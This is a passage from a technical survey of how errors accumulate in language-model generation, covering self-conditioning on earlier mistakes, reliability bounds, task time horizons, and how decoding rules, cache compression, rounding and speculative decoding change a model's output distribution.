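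Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The chat format also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh, and the reasoning that the researchers inspected didn't refer back to earlier totals. The user's messages all stay in the conversation, so the model can work out the sum without relying on its earlier replies, which isn't possible in many real tasks.

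Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Its accuracy still fell as the error rate rose, even when the researchers generated earlier reasoning to match the artificial replies. Instructions to recheck the previous total helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks soon filled its context window. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from those instructions and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

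Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better. This suits the running sum because the latest total contains all the information needed for the next step. *LEAD* (2026) reports that, across several models and benchmarks, separating a long task into isolated steps improved reliability more than shortening the context did. However, isolation prevents a model from correcting earlier work, because that work is no longer in its context. The method in *LEAD* therefore looks a few steps ahead and combines overlapping predictions, which keeps enough context to catch some errors.

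Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read annotated failures of AI agents and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (questions that require web search and other tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled self-conditioning. For example, agents repeated a failed action or kept rewording the same useless search. These percentages are rough, because nobody reran the tasks with the early mistakes removed.

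### Separating errors from length

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses a task in which earlier answers shouldn't affect later ones. The model reads a DNA sequence and writes the complement of each letter, swapping A with T and C with G. Editing one letter of the output doesn't change the right answer for any other letter.

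Across six tasks and more than 50 models, errors earlier in an answer correlated strongly with an error on the next item. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. This alone doesn't show that early errors cause later ones, because a hard problem or a weak model produces mistakes both early and late. The scoring also matches each item to the answer key by position, so a model that skips one DNA letter is misaligned from then on and matches the key only by chance, about a quarter of the time.

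The DNA experiment avoids most of these problems. The researchers edited the model's own output, corrupting correct letters or fixing wrong ones, and had the model write the next letter again. More errors in the prefix made the next letter less likely to be right. Errors anywhere in the output had roughly twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters. Corrupting correct letters lowered accuracy more than fixing wrong ones raised it, so cleaning up a context may not restore all the accuracy lost to errors.

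Length also had its own effect, which the researchers estimated statistically rather than by changing the length. With the share of errors held fixed, accuracy fell by about 43 percentage points as length increased, and 95% of that drop occurred within the first 67 letters. Although the drop is substantial, Amit and colleagues describe it as a bounded background effect, whereas errors continue to affect accuracy throughout the answer.

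An error can also persist without causing any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in sequence without thinking. For each record, the model wrote a running count, added two numbers and flagged any code that had appeared before. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count by 10 in one of the model's own replies. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Every later count was wrong, but each was one more than the last, so a measure like turn accuracy would register no new errors.

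Reminding the model of the true count before every message corrected it within two steps, but a single reminder was less reliable. In a related test, irrelevant text before each message caused the counting errors, and Serval gave one reminder after the first error in each of 15 runs. In five runs the model never returned to the right count, and in four others it recovered for at least five steps but later went wrong again. The same irrelevant text had caused counting errors in all 20 runs of an earlier, longer test, so a context doesn't have to contain mistakes to cause them.

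Duplicate detection got worse for at least one reason besides earlier errors. The rate of first mistakes in flagging repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. In an exploratory check, Serval counted only steps with no previous error of any kind, and the rate still rose, from 0.1% to 1.3%, though this comparison includes only five errors after the first 200 steps. The later records also included repeats from much further back, which are harder to recognize.

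*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorts 6,967 mistakes from software and computer-use tasks into fresh ones and consequences of earlier ones. Fresh mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run but only 39% in the last third. The paper attributes this to one error making the next far more likely. The share could also fall if agents made fresh mistakes at a constant rate, because earlier mistakes accumulate and can continue to affect later steps.

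### Repeating an earlier answer

The wrong replies in the running-sum task were answers to earlier turns. A wrong answer to the current question is more likely to mislead the model. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 problems about shapes and their intersections. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% when a wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and by 39% when the user suggested it.

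Seven smaller open models often copied a wrong answer placed in their context. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the researchers picked a wrong option at random and inserted it as the model's earlier reply. After five repetitions, between 65% and 94% of each model's mistakes were that option. Choosing among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. The models' answers also became less varied. For Gemma2-9B, the average entropy over the four options fell from 0.86 bits to 0.20 after five repetitions and to zero after ten. A model's accuracy on a question without the misleading context poorly predicted how well it would resist the wrong answer.

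Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy even though it could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering, so thinking doesn't protect every model from every kind of mistake in its context. The protection that Sinha and colleagues found may depend on the task, because a model has no reason to repeat an old total, whereas an old answer to the same question could still be correct. A larger reasoning budget might also have helped, but Nam and colleagues didn't test one.

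Models can introduce wrong answers into a conversation without anyone planting them. Laban and colleagues (2025), whose work Nam and colleagues summarize, had users reveal a problem's details over several turns. Models often answered before they had enough information. Even after the last turn supplied the missing information, those premature answers lowered their accuracy.

Something similar can happen within a single reply. Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the term snowballing for cases where a model gives a false answer and then generates further false statements to support it, including some that it correctly labels as false when asked about them separately. These supporting statements may be entirely consistent with the prefix. The problem starts with the early answer, which is one reason it helps to reason before answering.

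### When later tokens can undo an error

The opposite view, that errors are permanent, has a formal version. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines sequence fidelity as the probability that a model's output stays within some tolerance of a reference answer. If every step has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of leaving that tolerance, fidelity over $T$ tokens is at most

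$$\gamma\,e^{-\varepsilon T},$$

where $\gamma$ is at most 1 and shrinks as earlier deviations make later ones more likely.

The proof assumes that adding tokens never brings two texts closer together, so later tokens can't undo an error. This is true by definition if the distance counts mismatched tokens. But the assumption fails for many useful measures, including the number of failed tests, which Majumdar suggests for code. If line 3 of a program sets a variable to the wrong value, the program may fail its tests if it ends there but pass them if line 10 sets the right value. Later tokens can also correct a mistake in a worked solution if the score depends on the final answer.

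Experiments also show that the assumption does not hold for language models in general. In the study where a teacher model finished a student model's failed maths solutions, the teacher still reached the right answer 29% of the time when it took over at the last cutoff.

Majumdar also considers a distance based on meaning, which becomes positive only once the model has written something from which it can no longer reach the target. No later token can then undo an error, but only because the definition excludes errors that the model could undo. The rate $\varepsilon$ must therefore count only irrecoverable errors, and the theorem assumes that this rate never falls below a fixed level, which is the point in dispute.

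A model usually needs some sign that it has made a mistake before it can recover. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, concludes that models asked to correct their reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve and sometimes get worse. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors that are especially hard to find through self-correction. Amit and colleagues found that reasoning made models more accurate but made their confidence a poorer guide to which parts of an answer were wrong.

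A verifier can supply the missing signal. Miranda's example is the proof assistant Lean, which checks every step of a formal proof and lets a program reject a bad step and try again. Suppose 1% of a model's steps are wrong and a verifier catches 99% of those. After retries, about one accepted step in 10,000 is wrong, and the length at which the model has a 50% chance of success grows from 69 steps to about 6,900. The chance of success still decays exponentially with length, but a hundred times more slowly. A perfect verifier would remove this decay, as long as the model eventually found a valid step. However, a valid step can still lead to a dead end, and a verifier that only checks individual steps won't detect that.

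Arbuzov and colleagues make a different objection to LeCun's formula. They argue that most tokens carry almost no risk and that reliability depends on a small number $k$ of key tokens:

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{other}})^{n-k}.$$

If key tokens make up 9% of the text and go wrong 1% of the time, and no other token ever does, the chance of a correct answer halves every 766 tokens instead of every 69. The decay is still exponential. For it to be slower than exponential, the number of key tokens, $k$, must grow more slowly than the length of the text, and errors at other tokens must become rarer as the text grows. With an error rate of 0.01% at the other tokens, only about 37% of 10,000-token answers would have no such error.

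Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that the number of key tokens grows slowly and may level off. But they also describe the *share* of key tokens as stable, which would make the number grow in proportion to length. As evidence for a limit, they cite a method that discards 99% of the context with little loss of accuracy. That result shows that a model needs to read little of its context, but it doesn't show that few of the tokens it writes can go wrong.

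### How long tasks have become

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With reasoning, the figures in 2025 were much higher. The last column applies the horizon formula to them:

| Model | Additions in one reply | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
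| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These are rates of *uncorrected* errors, because only the final total is scored, and a model may fix a mistake in its reasoning before it answers. Addition is unusually easy for a long task, because in theory a network can add many numbers in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of 2×2 matrices, where each result depends on the one before. Reasoning made a large difference there too, and without it no model could multiply even two matrices.

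*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a stricter test. A model carried out MD5, a procedure for computing a file's checksum, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. At 99% accuracy per call, only 14% of runs would finish without an error. To make the arithmetic more reliable, the researchers sampled each basic operation several times and took the most common result. If the errors in three samples are independent, a majority vote reduces a 1% error rate to at most 0.03%, and the success rate over 196 calls rises to at least 94%. Voting helps much less when the samples share a mistake, which may be why it barely improved Gemma3's performance on the running sum.

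For realistic work, the best-known measure is the time horizon from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the original trend, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026), a rate that multiplies it by more than 1,000 in six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

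If the risk of failure were constant over time, a one-hour horizon would mean a 50% chance of failure in each hour of human work, and a ten-hour horizon would mean about 7%. The growth in METR's trend rules out any fixed limit on task length near what models could manage in 2023. It doesn't refute the exponential formula, because the same growth could come from a lower error rate, better recovery or both. A time horizon is based only on whether tasks succeed, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes the model made and repaired.

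The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. METR says it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

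The relation between how long a task takes a human and how hard it is for a model gives more direct evidence against a constant risk. If every minute carried the same risk, a model that completes 90% of three-minute tasks would complete only 35% of thirty-minute tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is thus a much bigger step for a model than from 3 minutes to 30. This makes human time a poor substitute for the number of steps in LeCun's formula, at least for short tasks.

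## How decoding rules and approximate inference add divergence

The derivations so far assume that a program samples every token exactly from $q$, which it rarely does in practice. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured models' average accuracy on maths problems at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, both of which change the probabilities. The hardware also doesn't compute $q$ exactly, because it rounds numbers and often uses approximations that save memory. Each of these changes replaces $q$ with another distribution, $r$, and the chain rule applies to $r$ in the same way.

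Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) point out in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* that the common decoding rules, including greedy decoding, are all equivalent to sampling from an adjusted next-token distribution. We can therefore find the divergence each rule adds by comparing the adjusted distribution with the original.

### Truncated sampling

Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.95. Both rules drop the other tokens and rescale the rest. If $K$ is the set of kept tokens at a prefix and $Z(x_{<t})$ is their total probability under $q$, then

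$$r(v\mid x_{<t})=\begin{cases}q(v\mid x_{<t})/Z(x_{<t}) & \text{if } v\in K,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The log-ratio of $r$ to $q$ is $-\log Z(x_{<t})$ for every kept token, so the per-step KL is also $-\log Z(x_{<t})$. The chain rule gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim r}\big[-\log Z(x_{<t})\big],$$

where the prefixes come from the truncated rollouts. With top-p at 0.95, $Z$ is at least 0.95, so each token adds at most 0.051 nats, and 1,000 tokens add at most 51 nats. Top-k has no such limit. If 1,000 words are equally likely and $k$ is 50, then $Z$ is 0.05 and the step adds 3.0 nats. The opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|r)$, is infinite if the rule ever removes a token that $q$ could have generated.

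If top-p removed exactly 5% of the probability at every step, the KL divergence of the truncated distribution from the plain one would be about 51 nats over 1,000 tokens. This is very large. A plain rollout of that length would avoid all the removed tokens with probability $0.95^{1000}\approx e^{-51}$, and more than half of plain rollouts would contain a removed token within the first 14 tokens.

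But this distance is measured from the model, and the truncated text may still be closer to the data. In the original G/B example, top-p at 0.95 keeps only G after a G, so every rollout is a hundred G's. The KL from the model is 1.0 nats, but the reverse KL from the data falls from 15.8 nats to 0.10, the value found earlier for a model that never writes a first B. The forward KL is again infinite.

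Truncation helps here because the model's low-probability tokens are usually errors. It also removes the correct ones, which makes the forward KL infinite.

### The same change, one step at a time

Multiplying the truncated next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text that contains only kept tokens:

$$r(x)=\frac{q(x)}{\prod_{t=1}^{T}Z(x_{<t})}.$$

A decoding rule could instead restrict whole texts. If $S$ is the set of texts that the rule allows, and $q(S)$ is their total probability, the restricted distribution is $q_S(x)=q(x)/q(S)$ for $x$ in $S$. Dividing by $q(S)$ keeps the relative probabilities of the allowed texts the same. Truncating step by step divides each text's probability by the product of the $Z$ values along its path, which differs between texts. With top-p at 0.95 and 1,000 tokens, this can multiply a text's probability by anywhere from 1 to about $10^{22}$.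 Texts gain the most when they pass through prefixes where the rule removed a lot of probability.

The KL from the model splits into two parts accordingly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)=-\log q(S)+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q_S).$$

The first part is the divergence caused by the restriction itself, since no distribution confined to $S$ can be closer to $q$ by this measure. The second is the extra divergence from applying the restriction one token at a time. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proves that rescaling the probabilities of the allowed tokens is the smallest possible change at each step, measured in the same KL. But making the smallest change at every step does not give the smallest change to the whole text.

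### When a constraint leads to a bad prefix

The second part can be large when the output has to follow a format, such as a programming language or a fixed list of answers. The usual method, constrained decoding, removes every token that would make a valid output impossible and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

For example, suppose a form allows the ratings "very good", "very bad" and "quite bad", but mistakenly omits "quite good". The model begins with "very" 40% of the time and "quite" 60%. It then writes "good" with probability 0.9 after "very" and 0.99 after "quite".

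| Rating | Model without the constraint | Constraint at each step | Constraint on whole ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 36% | 36% | 88.7% |
| very bad | 4% | 4% | 9.9% |
| quite bad | 0.6% | 60% | 1.5% |
| quite good | 59.4% | not allowed | not allowed |

Both possible first words can lead to a valid rating, so the constraint changes nothing at the first step. After "quite", it allows only "bad". Without the constraint, 95% of the model's ratings are favourable, but with it, 64% of the ratings recorded on the form are unfavourable. If the constraint applied to whole ratings instead of word by word, 11% would be unfavourable.

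The KL from the model is 2.76 nats with the step-by-step constraint and 0.90 nats with the constraint on whole ratings. All 2.76 nats come from the second step when the first word is "quite", where $Z$ is 0.01, although the choice of first word caused the problem.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without a constraint. When they imposed a grammar that allowed any five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model chose 0 as the first digit about half the time, and the grammar then forced four more zeros. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates that even a model that finds all strings equally likely would write 00000 half the time under this grammar, instead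 of one time in 17.

The correct probabilities have to take account of what can follow. Let $c(x_{\le t})$ be the probability that the model, writing freely after the first $t$ tokens, would produce a valid text. Restricting whole texts gives

$$q_S(x_t\mid x_{<t})=q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\frac{c(x_{\le t})}{c(x_{<t})}.$$

In the ratings example, $c$ is 1 after "very" and 0.01 after "quite". Constrained decoding effectively treats every positive $c$ as 1. Computing $c$ exactly requires summing over all possible continuations, which is impractical for a neural network.

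Park and colleagues therefore estimate $c$ from earlier attempts. Their method, ASAp, starts with ordinary constrained decoding and records how much probability the grammar removed along each path. After generating 00000 once, it makes the first 0 less likely next time because that path had very little valid probability. The estimates converge to the right values, but sometimes very slowly. On one programming problem, 1,588 of 2,000 samples from ASAp were correct, compared with 12 from constrained decoding. On another, where ASAp had not come close to converging, it produced 69 correct samples, compared with 363 from constrained decoding.

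*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Rejection sampling generates text without constraints and discards invalid results. It is exact from the first sample but wasteful when valid texts are rare. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the waste by recording invalid prefixes and avoiding them in later attempts, without changing the relative probabilities of valid texts.

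Removing tokens causes this distortion, and the extra divergence that comes with it, only when the constraint removes different amounts of probability along different valid paths. If every valid output must start with an opening brace and the model gives that brace a probability of 0.01, forcing it adds 4.6 nats of divergence. But all valid outputs share this factor, so their relative probabilities don't change.

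### Temperature and whole-text sharpening

Temperature $\tau$ raises each next-token probability to the power $\alpha=1/\tau$ and rescales. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. It is tempting to assume that this has the same effect as raising the probability of each whole text to the power $\alpha$, but the same path-dependent product gets in the way. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the two distributions in a form that makes the difference easy to see:

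$$r_{\text{temp}}(x)=\frac{q(x)^\alpha}{\prod_t Z_t(x_{<t})},\qquad r_{\text{power}}(x)=\frac{q(x)^\alpha}{Z},$$

where $Z_t(x_{<t})=\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<t})^\alpha$ and $Z$ is a single constant.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives a two-token example, adjusted slightly here so the probabilities add up to 1. The model writes "ab" with probability 0.44, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.28 each. Sharpening whole texts with $\alpha=2$ squares these probabilities to 0.194, 0.078 and 0.078, which makes "a" the first token 55% of the time after rescaling. With a temperature of 0.5, "a" comes first only 38% of the time.

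The difference comes from the second step. Only one continuation can follow "a", so $Z_2$ is 1. Two equally likely continuations can follow "b", so $Z_2$ is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the weight of both texts that begin with "b". Low temperature therefore favours a first token with many mediocre continuations over one with a single good continuation.

Karan and Du argue that this matters for reasoning, where a step that looks promising may lead to many weak arguments. Their sampler starts with an ordinary draft, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. It keeps the new version or returns to the old one, with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under $q^\alpha$ and how likely the rewriting was to produce it. After enough rounds, the texts follow the power distribution. In practice the sampler stops early and works through the text in blocks, so the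 result is approximate.

On the MATH500 benchmark, this method nearly matched the accuracy of the same base models after reinforcement learning, and it did better on some programming tasks, without any training. However, it generates a lot of text that it then discards. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proposes an approximation that needs less computation. It starts from low-temperature sampling and corrects for the likely continuations.

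### Repetition loops

Greedy decoding is top-k sampling with $k=1$. In the G/B example, it produces only G's if the prompt ends in G. If the prompt ends in B, it produces only B's, because the token that would end the run has only a 10% probability.

Real loops can be harder to leave, because each repetition makes the next one more likely. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this by pasting a sentence into the context up to 100 times and recording the probability a transformer assigned to each of its tokens. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies raised the average probability almost steadily until it levelled off. The effect appeared even with sentences of random words, but it was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned high probability, the kind greedy decoding produces. In their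 human-written training text, only 0.02% of sentences repeated the previous one.

This resembles self-conditioning, with a repeated sentence in place of a wrong answer, and again the prediction may be accurate. The decoding rule then makes a probable repetition certain. If the model gives each token of a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.99, plain sampling has an 18% chance of leaving the loop during each repetition. Greedy decoding never leaves it. Top-p sampling at 0.95 doesn't either, because the repeated token alone passes the threshold and the rule removes every alternative.

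Self-reinforcement helps explain why a loop continues, but it is a weaker explanation of why one starts. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of looping in models trained to imitate a larger teacher. On AIME problems, they counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher looped in only 4%. A student that had learned the teacher's distribution perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so the difference has to come from errors in learning.

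A small calculation illustrates one of their explanations. Suppose the teacher takes the next step of a proof with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. The student has learned when to restate a fact but can't tell which of five possible next steps is right. Under maximum likelihood, the best it can do is give each of the five steps a probability of 0.14 and restating a probability of 0.3. With greedy decoding, the teacher advances the proof, while the student restates the fact and then faces the same choice again.

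The same student looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest, as this explanation predicts. When Pipis and colleagues switched to the teacher just before one of the student's loops, the teacher continued with greedy decoding and didn't get stuck. Raising the temperature mostly stopped the loops because the added randomness let the students escape them. It didn't make the students better at finding the right step, and their answers remained longer than the teacher's.

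### Compressing the model's memory

Some changes to $q$ are side effects of reducing the compute or memory that generation needs. For each token in the prefix, a transformer stores numbers called keys and values, which it uses when predicting later tokens. Storing them in this KV cache avoids recomputing them at every step, but the cache takes about 15 gigabytes for a 100,000-token prefix in a 32-billion-parameter model. Compression methods shrink it by dropping some entries or storing entries less precisely.

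*VeriCache* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far compressing the KV cache moves the next-token distribution. It used the chain rule to compute $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)$ over prefixes generated by $q$, where $q$ is the model with its full cache and $r$ is the same model with a compressed one. When KVzip, which drops less important entries, shrank the cache to a quarter of its size, the per-step KL averaged about 0.023 nats at a temperature of 0.5. The total after 250 tokens was about 6 nats.

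So the log-ratio $\log\frac{q(x)}{r(x)}$ averages 6 over texts written with the full cache. On geometric average, the compressed model gives these texts $e^{-6}$, or about 1/400, of their original probability. The probability that the compressed model writes the same text as the full one is far smaller, though Yao and colleagues give it as $e^{-6}$. If the full model's text has an entropy of 1 nat per token, a typical 250-token text has a probability of about $e^{-250}$ with the full cache and $e^{-256}$ with the compressed one. The ratio $e^{-6}$ also doesn't mean that only one text in 400 is still correct.

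The measurement can't support their further claim that the error compounds until the model drifts off its learned distribution, because all its prefixes come from the full-cache model. On those prefixes the KL grew roughly linearly, so each step added about the same amount. Any amplification would occur on prefixes written with the compressed cache. In one coding example, the compressed-cache model started well and went clearly wrong after about 200 lines, which is consistent with amplification.

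Separate tests with a 30-billion-parameter coding model measured the practical damage from the same compression. The share of code changes in a valid format fell to near zero relative to the full cache, and the share of function calls that exactly matched the reference fell below 10% of its full-cache level. F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, stayed above 75% of its full-cache level. One wrong character can invalidate a code change without much effect on the overlap.

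The number of nats alone doesn't predict this kind of failure. Top-p sampling at 0.95 has infinite KL in the direction that Yao and colleagues measured, yet people routinely generate code with it. Top-p removes tokens to which the model assigns low probability, but compression can remove information about the prefix, such as the exact name of a variable, and the model may then assign high probability to the wrong name.

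### Rounding and near ties

Even with a full cache, rounding can make two runs of the same model produce different texts. It also causes the mismatch between sampling and training programs in reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's answers differed between at least some of the combinations on more than 90% of MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.

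In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" on the first setup and "have" on the second, and the rest of the answer changed too.

The rounding difference would hardly have affected plain sampling at this step, since the total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.03. But greedy decoding puts all its probability on one text, so if two setups produce different texts, the total variation distance between their output distributions is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions, however small the rounding difference.

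A user can get different outputs from the same prompt and settings. Servers process several people's requests together, and the size of this batch affects how the program groups numbers when it adds them, which can change how the sums are rounded. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch sizes as the largest source of nondeterminism. Its remedy is to replace the addition routines with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size.

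That makes repeated runs match within one number format, but outputs can still differ between formats. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on identical hardware. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of greedy outputs differed. A 1.1-billion-parameter model gave different outputs on 59 of 100 maths problems. Where the outputs split, the median gap between the top two scores (before the softmax) was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the scores were exactly tied. In comparable outputs that agreed, the median gap was 5.9. The rounding error inside the network was about the same in both groups, so whether the outputs differed depended mostly on how close the top two scores were.

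Differences in the text often didn't affect whether the answer was correct. On programming problems, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote identical code in the two formats only 26% of the time, but both versions passed or both failed 97.6% of the time. Correctness changed more often in maths, where the same model's answer was right in one format and wrong in the other on 19% of problems.

Du and colleagues also tried recomputing the final layer in 32-bit precision at the roughly 1% of steps where the top two scores were nearly tied. This raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor and added less than 4% to the running time. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated.

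### Checking a draft against the full model

Approximations needn't change the output if the exact model checks them. VeriCache uses the compressed cache only to write a draft. The full-cache model then predicts the token at every position of the draft in a single pass. Under greedy decoding, the program keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from the full model's choice, replaces that token, discards the rest, and starts a new draft. Each check typically accepted 25 to 40 drafted tokens, and the system generated text up to four times as fast as full-cache decoding. The output was the same apart from differences caused by hardware rounding.

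This is a form of speculative decoding. The original method uses a separate, smaller model for the draft and also works with sampling. Let $d$ be the draft model's next-token distribution. The program accepts a drafted token $v$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{q(v)}{d(v)}\right).$$

If speculative sampling rejects a token proposed by the draft model, it draws a replacement $v$ with probability proportional to $\max(q(v)-d(v),\,0)$, where $q$ is the target model's distribution and $d$ is the draft model's. The replacement is therefore always a token to which the draft model gives less probability than the target model does.

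To see why this works, take the earlier distributions for the word after "the cat", with the data's probabilities as the target and Model A as the draft:

| | sat | slept | flew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Target probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Added after a rejection | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The program always accepts "sat", accepts "slept" half the time and never accepts "flew". It rejects a draft token 30% of the time, and the replacement is always "sat", the only word to which the draft model gives less probability than the target model does. The output follows the target distribution exactly. In general, accepted drafts contribute $\min(q,d)$ to a token's probability and replacements contribute $\max(q-d,0)$, which add up to $q$. Leviathan and colleagues prove that the rejection rate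 is the total variation distance between the two models' distributions.

Draft errors don't accumulate in speculative decoding, because the program discards everything after the first rejected token. The next draft starts from a prefix with the same distribution as if the target model had generated it alone. A poor draft model only slows generation. If the program drafts five tokens at a time and accepts each with probability 0.8, it produces an average of 3.7 tokens per pass of the target model.

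Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, used a 4-billion-parameter draft model to make a 70-billion-parameter model 2 to 2.5 times as fast. On programming problems, the larger model scored 47.0% with the method and 45.1% without it. They expected the two procedures to have the same output distribution but produce different texts, because the procedures differ in rounding and in how they use random numbers. Even under greedy decoding, a single near tie between tokens can make the outputs diverge.

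The guarantee also depends on how the program replaces rejected tokens. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a widely used shortcut draws the replacement from $q$. In the example, this would give "sat" a probability of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74 instead of 0.8, and "slept" 0.26 instead of 0.2. The program never corrects this error, which therefore changes later prefixes and adds to the sequence-level divergence like any other per-step error.

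The exact version reproduces whatever target it is given, including the target's mistakes and any changes made by top-p or temperature. If the target is the original G/B model, 63% of 100-token texts would still contain a B, even if the draft model matched the data perfectly.

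## Training on the model's own prefixes

The G/B model can't learn what to write after a B from a sampling rule, and it learns little about this from ordinary training because B's are rare in the data. One remedy is to train the model on prefixes it wrote itself. The corpus has no next token for those prefixes, so these methods need another target, and they differ mainly in which one they use.

### Scheduled sampling

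Scheduled sampling changes the prefix but keeps the corpus's next token as the target. At each position, the training program keeps the real token in the prefix with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise replaces it with one from the model. Bengio and colleagues started at $\varepsilon=1$, which is teacher forcing, and lowered it during training.

On image captions, replacing some of the real words in the training prefixes with the model's own raised the BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.6. Replacing them with uniformly random words gave 29.2, so some of the gain came from noise in the prefix rather than from the model's own mistakes. A model trained entirely on its own prefixes scored only 11.2.

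Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that the method can favour a wrong model even with unlimited data. The proof needs only two tokens. If the program keeps the real first token, the loss on the second is the usual one. If it replaces the first token with a sample from $q$, the target is still the second token of the *original* sequence, which has nothing to do with the sample. The best prediction is then $p_2$, the overall distribution of second tokens in the data. Up to a constant, the average loss is

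$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,q_1)+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{x_1\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_1)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_1)\big)\Big]+(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{x_1\sim q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_2\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_1)\big)\Big],$$

where $p_1$ and $q_1$ are the distributions of the first token. The middle term rewards a model for using the first token, and the last term rewards it for ignoring the first token.

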